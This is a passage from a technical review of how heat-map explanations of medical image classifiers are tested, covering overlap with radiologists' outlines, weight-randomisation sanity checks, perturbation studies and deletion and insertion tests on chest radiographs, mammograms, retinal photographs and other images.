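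The maps had a higher IoU than the human benchmark on two findings, atelectasis and consolidation, and the margin for consolidation was 128.1%. Their hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding. A difference in drawing style may explain part of this. Qiu found that the benchmark radiologists' outlines typically had only 68% of the area of the reference outlines. An outline of that size cannot score above 0.68 even if it lies entirely inside the reference, so the benchmark radiologists could mark the right place and still get a poor IoU. A large highlighted area on a map may happen to fit a generously drawn reference outline better.

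Disagreement between readers also limits how well any map can score. The benchmark radiologists' highest average IoU was 0.720, for enlarged hearts. In *CheXthought* (2026), a much larger dataset of chest radiograph readings, the regions that two readers marked on the same image had an average IoU of 0.60. A map that scores 0.60 against one reader may therefore be about as good as a second reader.

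Attribution maps from more recent networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two classifiers on radiographs from another hospital and tested their Grad-CAM maps on 520 findings from CheXlocalize. The hit rate was 0.575 for a convolutional network and 0.381 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists.

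### Comparing a map with a misplaced box

A hit rate of 0.575 is less impressive if a map could score well by chance. The reference outlines in CheXlocalize typically cover 19% of the radiograph, so a random point would hit a finding of typical size about one time in five. A map can also do well on enlarged hearts without responding to anything particular to the patient, because the heart is always in roughly the same place. Chapagai and colleagues found that their convolutional network's maps hit 96% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital but only 5% of cases of pleural thickening in radiographs from Vietnam.

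Qiu checked for this with a control borrowed from research on everyday photographs. A program draws a box around the map's hot region, then places copies of the box a short distance away, at a random place and at the centre of the image. The map passes for a given finding only if its own box reaches the required overlap, just 10%, significantly more often than the best of the three moved boxes in each of three training runs. On one dataset, a moved box reached that overlap for every enlarged heart, so the test could not show any skill at localisation for that finding.

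The table gives the number of CheXlocalize findings on which maps and radiologists scored higher than the moved boxes. The first column uses the share of the predicted box that lies inside the reference box, and the second uses IoU. The totals differ because Qiu excluded findings on which a moved box already scored close to the maximum.

| | Share of predicted box | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
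| Grad-CAM | 2 of 8 | 3 of 10 |
| Benchmark radiologists, scored against the reference | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Reference radiologists, scored against the benchmark | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

Grad-CAM averaged 0.598 on the first measure, slightly below the moved boxes' 0.606. The radiologists' result of 7 of 8 shows that the control can be beaten, but it overstates their lead. It fell to 4 of 8 when Qiu swapped the two groups, because one group drew tighter outlines than the other. The comparison also includes only findings that both groups marked, which makes the task easier for the radiologists. The test is deliberately strict, so the maps may locate more findings than the table shows.

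### Small lesions in the eye and the breast

Diabetic retinopathy is a harder test for coarse maps because its signs are tiny and scattered across the retina. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models*, Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2026) adapted large networks already trained on general images. One, based on the vision transformer DINOv2, reached an AUROC of 0.907 on photographs from a dataset not used in its training. The team compared this classifier's Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps with expert outlines of four kinds of lesion in 49 photographs that it had correctly labelled as diseased.

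The average IoU was 0.068 for Grad-CAM and 0.070 for HiResCAM. The hottest pixel fell on a lesion in 6 of the 49 photographs with Grad-CAM and in 8 with HiResCAM, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, Grad-CAM had no hits and HiResCAM had one.

Some of this failure was unavoidable because the maps were coarse. They had 16 × 16 cells for a photograph 224 pixels wide, so each cell covered 196 pixels. If a microaneurysm covers 10 pixels and the map highlights only the cell that contains it, the IoU is only about 10/196 = 0.05. The hit rate isn't limited in this way, but a peak in the middle of the right cell can still miss the lesion. Verma and colleagues describe their scores as evidence of limited spatial overlap, not as a test of faithfulness.

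Results on mammograms are better but still modest. Pesapane and colleagues cite a benchmark by Cerekci and colleagues in which Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.41 and two related methods had hit rates of 0.30 and 0.35. The hit rates rose by at most 0.01 when the benchmark counted only cancers that the classifier had detected, so missed cancers do not explain the poor localisation.

An average can also hide differences between patients. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tested maps on 1,345 mammograms with cancer, counting a hit if the map's peak fell within 5 mm of the lesion. Dense breast tissue looks white, as many tumours do, and can hide them. Grad-CAM's peak hit 44% of lesions in dense breasts and 58% in other breasts, even though a random point would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts than in others.

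Maps were worse for women with dense breasts, but density itself may not be the main cause. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, made up 59% of the lesions in dense breasts and 32% in other breasts. Maps located them much less well than solid lumps. After adjusting for this and other differences between the cases, Jaheen estimated a gap of 7.6 hits per 100 cancers instead of 14.1. The smaller gap was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

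### What a poor or a good match can mean

Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor match may mean that the model used the wrong part of the image, that the attribution method highlighted an area the model did not use, or both. The table lists these possibilities, along with those that produce a good match.

| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the finding | Heat on the finding | Heat often elsewhere |
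| Model uses something else | Heat elsewhere | Heat anywhere, possibly on the finding |

Heat outside the expert's outline can therefore be a correct warning about a bad model or a false alarm about a good one, and the overlap score cannot distinguish the two. In the retinal photograph results, for example, the classifier may have relied on something other than the outlined lesions, but Grad-CAM may also be a poor choice for transformers. Chapagai and colleagues tested Grad-CAM against LIME and SHAP on their chest radiograph transformer. LIME and SHAP, which estimate importance by comparing the image with altered or substitute images, agreed fairly well with each other but only weakly with Grad-CAM.

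Separating the two causes requires testing the model as well as the map. Jaheen filled in each lesion with texture from the surrounding tissue and compared the drop in the cancer score with the drop from filling in other regions of the same shape. The score depended less on the lesion when the breast was dense. At least part of the difference between the two groups of women therefore seems to come from the classifiers rather than the maps, although the filling itself can affect a score.

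The outline may also be the wrong standard. Some cancers appear as a subtle asymmetry between the breasts or a distortion of the tissue, with no clear edge. Pesapane and colleagues add that a model that predicts cancer several years ahead may be right to rely on the breast's overall appearance, because there may be no lesion yet. A map that highlights areas outside the outline would then be correct but score low. This argument is weaker for a classifier meant to detect a visible lung nodule.

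A good match is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a map can match experts' outlines without explaining the classifier's predictions. Qiu made a map without using the classifier. A separate network, trained on radiographs without disease labels, compared each patch of an image with the same patch in 1,000 other radiographs and highlighted whatever looked unusual. The share of findings with an IoU of at least 0.1 was 0.504 for this map, 0.484 for class activation mapping and 0.533 for Grad-CAM. The map therefore matched the radiologists' boxes about as well as the two made from the classifier, though the study was too small to show that the three are equivalent.

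Qiu then multiplied the map of unusual patches by the class activation map. The score rose to 0.598, but in an occlusion test the combined map was less faithful to the classifier than class activation mapping or Grad-CAM. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the study used the same boxes to design and score the method. Still, the result shows that a developer can improve overlap while making the map less faithful to the classifier.

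Comparisons with outlines also leave out false alarms, because a healthy patient has no lesion to outline. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly the heat is concentrated on the chest instead of the rest of the image, which is cruder but works for every patient. For their convolutional network, the typical concentration was between 1.55 and 1.67 times that of an even spread, for both correct and incorrect positive results. At the training hospital, the measure separated correct from incorrect positives no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. The distance between the classifier's score and its threshold did better, at 0.65. Some of the apparent false alarms at that hospital may have been real findings, because the labels came from an automated search of written reports, but a doctor would still have learned very little from heat on the lungs about whether a positive result was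 right.

### Localisation as an aim in itself

Defenders of heat maps can reply that a map doesn't need to explain the classifier to be useful. If it directs a radiologist to the right part of the image, she can examine that part and decide for herself. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) makes this case for a chest radiograph system developed in Thailand. Its developers trained it only on whole-image labels, but its heat maps located 77.9% of the lesions in 4,549 cases with an IoU of at least 0.5, and marked an average of 0.58 wrong places per image. The share of lesions located ranged from 89.2% for lung opacity to 63.6% for pneumothorax, which is often a thin strip at the edge of the lung.

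These results are far better than the 14% that Qiu reported for class activation mapping at the same IoU. The two studies used different findings, images and scoring rules, so the comparison does not show which method is better. It does show that a system trained without outlines need not localise findings poorly. For a radiologist who wants help searching an image, the rates of correct and incorrect marks matter more than faithfulness.

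Developers who want to locate lesions can train a network to do so directly. A detector learns from boxes around lesions, and a segmenter learns from full outlines. Saporta and colleagues released their own outlines partly so that others could use them in training. The drawback is that experts need a great deal of time to outline thousands of images, while hospitals already have a written report for almost every one. This is the main practical argument for using heat maps to locate lesions. Developers could also train a classifier to produce neater maps, but when Akter and colleagues did something similar with brain tumours, better overlap did not consistently improve faithfulness.

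A detector's boxes are easier to evaluate than a heat map because developers can count the lesions the detector finds and its false marks. But the boxes do not explain a separate classifier's score. A product's detector could draw an accurate box around a patch of pneumonia while its classifier based the score on the word PORTABLE in the corner of the image.

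## How maps respond when the model or the image is changed

A map can match radiologists' boxes without depending on the classifier at all, as Qiu's map of unusual patches did. Comparing maps with outlines cannot reveal this, but researchers can test for it by changing the classifier and recomputing the map. They can also keep the classifier fixed and change the image to see whether the map and the prediction change together, and neither test needs an expert's outline.

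### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests that change the classifier. Both rest on the argument that if an untrained network produces the same map as a trained one, the map cannot explain anything the trained network learned.

The weight test destroys what a network has learned, one layer at a time:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
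2. Replace the weights of the last layer, next to the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Do the same to the layer before it, and continue until every layer is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact, to see which layers a map depends on.

For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a fresh network of the same design until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, so it does no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. In a medical version, a developer would assign diagnoses to CT scans at random and train a network on them. If the maps stayed the same, they would not explain how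 a scan relates to its diagnosis.

The networks in these experiments classified everyday photographs, handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Maps from the input gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues count these methods as passing. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, failed for the same reason. Maps from both methods looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without any trained network.

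Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, the shape of a bird was still visible in its map. A simpler relative of the method, which multiplies each pixel's slope by its brightness, shows why. Here are its maps for an invented image of four pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
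| Slopes, trained network | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Slopes, random network | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Map, trained network | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Map, random network | 0 | 0 | 5 | −10 |

The dark pixels get zero from any network, and the brightest pixel gets the largest value. If an overlay shows only the size of each value, the two maps are identical and their rank correlation is 1, but with signs it is −0.33. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar difference in real maps. The rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when they kept the signs, but stayed high when they ignored them. Whether the method passes therefore depends on whether the comparison includes the signs.

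### How similar is similar?

Many later studies use the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares two images in small windows and averages the results. If a and b are matching windows of the two maps, μ is the mean of a window, σ² its variance and σₐᵦ the covariance of the two, then:

SSIM = (2μₐμᵦ + c₁)(2σₐᵦ + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μᵦ² + c₁)(σₐ² + σᵦ² + c₂))

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no structure in common score about 0.

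Attribution maps are often blank over much of the image, which can inflate their scores under this formula. Where both maps are blank, every mean, variance and covariance is zero, so the fraction becomes c₁c₂/c₁c₂ = 1. Two maps that are blank in the same 80% of the image therefore score about 0.8, even if their highlights are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of measure matters. On a large photograph classifier, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were among the highest, close to those of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed.

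An SSIM value means little without a benchmark, such as the typical SSIM between two maps that should be unrelated.

### Eight methods on chest radiographs

Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, applied the weight test to radiology in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They tested eight methods on two public collections of chest radiographs, one with 10,675 images for pneumothorax and the other with 14,863 for pneumonia. The methods were the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM and XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients but highlights regions instead of single pixels. The team judged each method by four criteria.

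To test localisation, the team treated each pixel of a map as a separate guess about whether that pixel lay inside the expert's outline. At any cut-off, precision is the share of highlighted pixels inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the highlight covers. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) combines the two over all cut-offs, which avoids having to choose one. A perfect map scores 1. The low benchmark was the average of all the expert outlines in the training and validation images, a single blurry patch used for every patient. For a high benchmark, the team trained a segmenter for pneumothorax and a detector for pneumonia.

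The weight test measured the similarity between maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM). A method passed if its maps from the trained and fully random networks were less similar than the trained network's maps of two different patients, averaged over 50 random pairs of patients.

The other two criteria measure agreement between trained networks. Repeatability is the similarity of maps from two networks of the same design trained from different random starting weights. Reproducibility is the similarity of maps from networks of two different designs, here InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. For both, the low benchmark was an SSIM of 0.5, and the high benchmark was the agreement between two segmenters or two detectors.

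The table shows the collections on which each method passed, using only the low benchmarks.

| Method | Localises better than the average outline | Changes when weights are random | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated Gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
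| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

Every method failed at least one criterion on each collection, even against these easier benchmarks. The only pass against the high benchmarks was XRAI's repeatability on pneumonia, with an SSIM of 0.836 compared with 0.802 for two detectors.

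The average outline did surprisingly well. For pneumothorax, it had an AUPRC of 0.142, significantly better than four of the eight methods and not significantly different from three. For pneumonia, it scored 0.465, higher than every method except XRAI. XRAI scored 0.224 for pneumothorax, well below the segmenter's 0.404, and 0.519 for pneumonia, well below the detector's 0.596. SmoothGrad and its Integrated Gradients counterpart located pneumonia better when the network was random than when it was trained.

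If the average outline were treated as a ninth attribution method, it would beat most of the real methods at localisation and have perfect repeatability and reproducibility, because it is the same for every network. It would fail only the weight test, because randomising a network's weights would not change it. XRAI's failure in the weight test is therefore more serious than its other results might suggest. XRAI builds its regions from the structure of the image, so the shapes in its maps may stay the same however the weights change, and a lung-shaped region has a good chance of overlapping pneumonia.

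The results also raise doubts about the weight test. Three methods failed it on pneumothorax but passed it on pneumonia, although the network design and procedure were the same. Guided backpropagation passed on both collections, although it had failed on everyday photographs. The threshold may be part of the reason, because chest radiographs resemble one another much more than everyday photographs do. Maps of two different patients may therefore be quite similar, which would make the threshold easier to fall below.

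### Bones and eyes

Two later studies repeated the weight test on other kinds of medical image and got more favourable results. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, applied the same four criteria to X-rays of the arm, hand and shoulder, with abnormalities such as fractures, arthritis and metal implants. Five of six methods, including XRAI and Integrated Gradients, passed the weight test.

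No method met all four criteria, partly because Venkatesh and colleagues used radiologists as the benchmark. XRAI had the highest AUPRC of the methods, at 0.590, compared with 0.816 for the average radiologist. They measured repeatability by IoU instead of SSIM. The methods ranged from 0.427 to 0.551, so the best came fairly close to the radiologists' average of 0.613. When the network design changed, the range fell to between 0.250 and 0.502.

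Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, tested nine methods on 20 networks for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. They reduced each map to seven numbers, the shares of its highest-valued pixels that fell in each of six sectors of the optic disc and in the background, and calculated rank correlations between these numbers. After randomisation, all correlations were between about −0.25 and 0.25, so all nine methods passed the weight test.

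In a label test that was harder to pass, Sigut and colleagues changed the labels of half the training images and retrained the networks. For two of the four network designs, maps from guided backpropagation and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM that uses no gradients) still had median correlations near or above 0.5 with the original maps. The team therefore dropped both methods from the rest of the study.

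| Weight test | Adebayo and colleagues | Arun and colleagues, pneumothorax | Arun and colleagues, pneumonia | Venkatesh and colleagues | Sigut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Input gradient | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients | Mixed | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass | Not tested | Pass |
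| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail | Pass | Not tested |

Only Grad-CAM passed every time. Results for the other methods varied, so a developer can't cite a pass on retinal photographs as evidence about the same method on mammograms. Differences in measurement probably explain some of the disagreement. For example, a map summarized as seven numbers retains almost no information about the edges and textures that made guided backpropagation fail on photographs.

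### Whether the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a sound method can fail the weight test because of the task used to test it. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network also responds to it, so the two maps look alike. Photographs with a single object in the centre may have the same problem.

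In statistical terms, the task is a confounder: it affects both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore define the effect of training on a map as an average over several tasks that could involve the same image:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S is the map, Mₜ is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and the last term is the probability of task t given image x. The original weight test uses only one natural task. On this view, a method should be rejected only if the difference is near zero for the other tasks too.

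They then designed tasks in which trained and random networks should rely on different features. In one, they deleted the lower half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed a digit and a geometric shape in the same image and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A third used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. In these tasks, guided backpropagation's maps for trained networks clearly differed from those for random networks and highlighted the relevant object. The plain gradient did equally well on the two-object tasks, so the redesigned test gave no reason to prefer either method.

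Their evidence covers two methods and consists of example maps compared by eye, on images built to make the answer obvious. It shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but it doesn't make the method reliable in the cases where it failed. If a trained and a random network produce the same map of a radiograph, a doctor cannot tell from the map which network made it, whatever the reason for the match.

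Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that passing the weight test means very little. A map might change completely when the weights are randomized and still misplace the evidence the trained network used. Grad-CAM passed in all the studies above, but Draelos and Carin proved that it can highlight places that did not raise the score. The test can still rule out some bad methods.

### Should two equally accurate networks give the same map?

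Arun and colleagues counted low repeatability against a method because a radiologist would be unhappy to find the highlights in new places after a vendor retrained a product, if its accuracy had stayed the same. SmoothGrad had the worst repeatability on both datasets, with an SSIM of 0.176 for pneumothorax and 0.270 for pneumonia. Two separately trained segmenters agreed almost perfectly on pneumothorax, with an SSIM of 0.976.

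The comparison with segmenters is not quite fair, because segmenters are trained directly on experts' outlines of the area to mark, whereas a classifier may be able to detect the disease from any one of several parts of an image. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two networks' explanations need not agree, though they consider some agreement desirable.

Sigut and colleagues warn against treating high agreement between maps of different networks as a sign of a better method. If patients have pneumonia in both lungs, two networks could detect it equally well, one from the left lung and the other from the right. Faithful maps of these networks would not overlap. A method that highlighted both lungs for both networks would be perfectly repeatable but wrong about each network.

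In the glaucoma study, rank correlations between maps from networks of the same design mostly had medians between 0 and 0.25 for two designs and somewhat higher medians for the other two. Correlations between different designs averaged about 0.125. Correlations between trained and random networks were also within about 0.25 of zero, so retraining a network changed some maps almost as much as replacing it with a random one. These correlations could mean that the retrained networks used different parts of the eye or that the maps contained a lot of noise.

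Attribution maps can differ considerably between networks of similar accuracy. In *Architecture-aware Robustness Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, Thanusanth, Thuseethan and colleagues (2026) trained nine network designs on breast ultrasound images, with accuracies from 0.90 to 0.95. In input-gradient maps, the hottest pixel fell inside the lesion in 19% of cases with ResNet50 and 69% with CoAtNet, although ResNet50 was slightly more accurate. With SHAP, the range across all nine networks was narrower, from 32% to 56%. The test set had only about 80 images, so the accuracy gap between the best and worst networks is roughly four images.

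Thanusanth and colleagues use "robustness" in their title to refer to changes of network and mapping method. They did not test whether blurring the ultrasound images or adding noise changed the maps.

### Separating the map from the prediction

If a map explains a prediction, it should change when the prediction changes and stay put when the prediction does. These two properties are map responsiveness and map stability. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, combined them in one measure, the prediction-saliency correlation (PSC):

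PSC = correlation, over the test images, between D(pᵢ, pᵢ′) and D(mᵢ, mᵢ′)

Here pᵢ and mᵢ are the prediction and map for image i, and pᵢ′ and mᵢ′ are those for an altered copy. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they become more different. A PSC near 1 means that the alterations that changed the prediction most also changed the map most. Zhang and colleagues regard values above 0.5 as high.

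The researchers used optimisation, rather than random alteration, to find very small changes to the images in a test set of 202 chest radiographs. In one experiment, the changes had to reverse the prediction while keeping the map the same. In the other, they had to keep the prediction and move the map's highlight to a square in the top right corner, where no disease could be. The table gives the range of results across two networks and seven attribution methods, averaged over five findings.

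| | Prediction reversed, map held | Prediction held, map moved |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on altered images (0.88 before) | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.88 |
| SSIM with the original map | 0.76 to 0.88 | 0.32 to 0.54 |
| SSIM with the corner square | Not applicable | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| PSC | 0.02 to 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.13 |

The networks had an AUROC of 0.01, meaning they ranked almost every radiograph with a finding below almost every one without it. One patient's score for atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%, but the maps looked much the same. Grad-CAM maps were the hardest to move to the corner, but they resembled the square more than they resembled the original.

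The PSC adds little to these results. A correlation is informative only if both quantities vary, and the second experiment was designed to keep the predictions constant, so a value near zero is unsurprising. The SSIM figures in the first experiment would also be easier to interpret next to a benchmark like Arun and colleagues', because large blank areas can produce a score of 0.76. The second experiment is more convincing because the highlight moved to a place chosen in advance, which a blank background cannot explain.

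Zhang and colleagues also ran altered images through a commercial vendor's research prototype, without access to its internal workings. Its average AUROC over four findings fell by 8.6%, while the maps' SSIM stayed above 0.88. The team concludes that the maps could be irrelevant to the output. The averages alone don't establish this, because a drop of that size suggests that many predictions changed only a little, and for those patients the map should stay the same. The stronger evidence is individual radiographs where the prototype's score changed a lot but the map barely changed.

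### Could radiologists see the changes?

After practising on 150 labelled pairs, two radiologists tried to pick out the altered image in each of 270 pairs. The one with 15 years of experience in chest imaging was right in 121 pairs (44.8%), and the one with two years was right in 63 (23.3%). Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that the changes are hard to see, and suggest that experience may help.

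Someone who guessed would get about 135 pairs right, and usually between 119 and 151. The senior radiologist's result is within this range, so it shows no ability to spot the changes. The junior radiologist's result is too far below the range to be bad luck, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain it. The junior radiologist may have seen a real difference and consistently taken the altered image for the original, or someone may have swapped the labels when scoring the answers. In either case, this radiologist could tell the images apart in about 77% of pairs, so the changes were visible. Alternatively, the readers may have been allowed to answer that they saw no difference, with such answers counted as wrong. Guessing would then score below 50%, and the result would support the paper's conclusion.

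None of these explanations supports the idea that experience helps, since even the higher score was no better than chance. The doubt about visibility does not affect the networks' results.

### Ordinary noise and blur

Images found by optimisation show that either the map or the prediction can change without the other, but not how often this happens in a clinic, where no one is searching for the worst case. Random noise and blur are closer to what a cheap microscope or an unsteady hand produces.

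Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how Grad-CAM maps respond to changes in images of single blood cells, some infected with malaria parasites. They added random grain, black and white specks, or blur, each at six levels, and measured the rank correlation between the maps of the clean and altered images. The correlation stayed above 0.9 for mild changes and fell as the changes became more severe. Under the heaviest grain, the highlighted areas moved well away from their original positions.

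Blur affected the maps less than noise did. Blur removes fine texture but keeps the parasite's broad shape and position, which Grad-CAM's coarse grid mostly depends on. Noise disturbs the fine detail that a network's early layers respond to.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi warn that maps became unreliable at noise levels plausible in poorly equipped clinics, even when predictions were still correct. Their results allow a milder interpretation, because the networks' confidence fell before their accuracy did, and the stability of the maps closely followed confidence. A map that changes as the score for infection drops from 0.99 to 0.60 may correctly reflect a weaker case for the diagnosis, even though the label is the same. At the highest level of grain, the accuracy of one network, EfficientNet-B0, fell to about 50%, which is chance for two classes, so it would be undesirable for its map to stay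 the same.

Mild noise left both the map and the prediction nearly intact, whereas an optimised change that was similarly visible could reverse one and preserve the other. A developer who reports stable maps under mild noise has tested everyday conditions in one dataset, but has not shown that the map and the prediction must change together.

### Stable maps that explain nothing

A constant map is perfectly stable. Arun and colleagues' average outline, for example, would have a rank correlation of 1 with itself for any patient, network or amount of noise. In the malaria images, where the parasite often lies near the centre, a fixed central spot would be just as stable and would also look plausible. Real methods can come close to this. The RetinaGuard system's attention maps were stable but uninformative.

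Another flaw in stability tests is that they can make a good map look bad. A tester adds noise to an image and penalises the method if the map changes, but the noise may have changed the prediction too. In an example from *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025), faint random noise added to a small photograph caused the network to misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and slightly stronger noise raised the share to 85%. If the map of a misclassified copy is different, the network's error explains the difference, and the method may be working correctly.

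Kiourti and colleagues propose to compare maps only between images that the network treats alike. An altered image x̃ counts as similar to the original x if two conditions hold:

|f(x) − f(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖₂ ≤ ρ

The first limits the difference in the raw score for the predicted class, and the second limits the overall difference in pixels. For each original, they trained a generative network to produce such images. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the two maps:

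OSR(x) = average of ‖M(x) − M(x̃)‖₂ over the similar images

Lower OSR values mean greater stability. Kiourti and colleagues compared OSR with an older measure on two classifiers of chest radiographs, one with 94.5% accuracy and one deliberately undertrained to 76.5%. By the older measure, guided backpropagation was the third most stable method on the accurate classifier and the least stable on the undertrained one. OSR ranked the methods in the same order on both classifiers, which they take as a sign that it measures the method and not the network.

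That inference is open to doubt because the distance between two maps depends on the size of their values. A method that produces small numbers will tend to get a low OSR on any network, and a blank map would get zero, the best possible score. Relying on stability alone can mislead. In Kiourti and colleagues' own results, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method by their measure but the least faithful in a test that removed groups of pixels, while Integrated Gradients was less stable and more faithful.

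A classifier can also give two images the same score for different reasons. In the invented hospital that stamps PORTABLE on its radiographs, a small change could erase the stamp and make the pneumonia a little denser, leaving the classifier's score at 0.91. By Kiourti and colleagues' definition, the network could count as treating the two images alike. If the score now came from the lung instead of the stamp, a faithful map would have to shift to the lung, and that shift would count against it under OSR. To find out whether the evidence had changed, a tester would have to remove the stamp and the pneumonia separately and measure the score each time.

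## Removing the highlighted regions to test a map

Removing the stamp and the pneumonia separately works only if the tester already suspects both. Deletion and insertion tests extend the idea to any attribution map. A program removes or restores regions in the order the map ranks them and records the score at each step. No expert outline is needed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for pathology slides, recommends deletion and insertion tests for checking the faithfulness of maps made by random masking.

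### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, popularised both tests. Deletion works as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions and rank them by the map's values, highest first.
2. Record the classifier's score for the diagnosis on the intact image.
3. Replace the top region with something meant to carry no information, such as a grey patch, and record the score again.
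4. Repeat with the next region until none is left.
5. Plot the score against the share of the image removed, and calculate the area under the curve.

A faithful map should make the score drop early, so a smaller area is better. Here are two maps of the same radiograph, divided into four regions:

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
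| Second map | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Each step contributes its width times the average of the scores before and after it. For the first map, this gives (0.6 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.1) × 0.25 = 0.275. Both maps describe the same classifier and the same image, so the first map highlights the regions the classifier uses, provided that removing a region only took away its evidence.

Insertion instead starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the top-ranked regions first, so a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used a flat colour for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. They warned that an oval region restored to a flat canvas might look like a balloon to the classifier, whereas a blurred canvas avoids sharp edges. Blur is less useful for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

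Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, applied the insertion and deletion tests to four transformers that classified blood cells and breast ultrasound images. They concluded that Grad-CAM was consistently better than Gradient Attention Rollout, a class-specific version of attention rollout. However, across the eight combinations of network and dataset, Grad-CAM had the better insertion area in six but the better deletion area in only four. For one network on blood cells, its deletion area was 0.82, worse than the 0.60 for Gradient Attention Rollout.

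### When the patch itself changes the score

As with occlusion, a black patch can lower the score just by making the image unfamiliar. Suppose black patches confuse the classifier in the four-region example so badly that the score falls to 0.3 after the first patch, 0.2 after the second and 0.1 after the third, regardless of where the patches are placed. Every map, including a random one, would then get an area of 0.275.

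In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of everyday photographs. A convolutional network labelled a partly covered flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts were covered. Across many photographs, the network's predictions changed quickly even when the team blacked out the least relevant patches first.

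Jain and colleagues then removed image patches in the order given by four maps: the convolutional network's own, one from a network of the same design with different starting weights, one from a transformer, and a random one. All four orders changed the convolutional network's predictions at about the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish the network's own map from a random one.

Transformers can react to a patch too. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Muhumuza and Kalenzi, 2026) describes an attention head (one of the network's sets of attention weights) that often focused on text in the corner of chest radiographs. Covering the text with flat grey increased the head's attention to that corner. Filling the corner with texture from its surroundings reduced that attention in 158 of 200 images. This shows that a grey patch is not neutral, although the figures measure attention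 and not the effect on diagnosis.

### Seven methods on breast MRI

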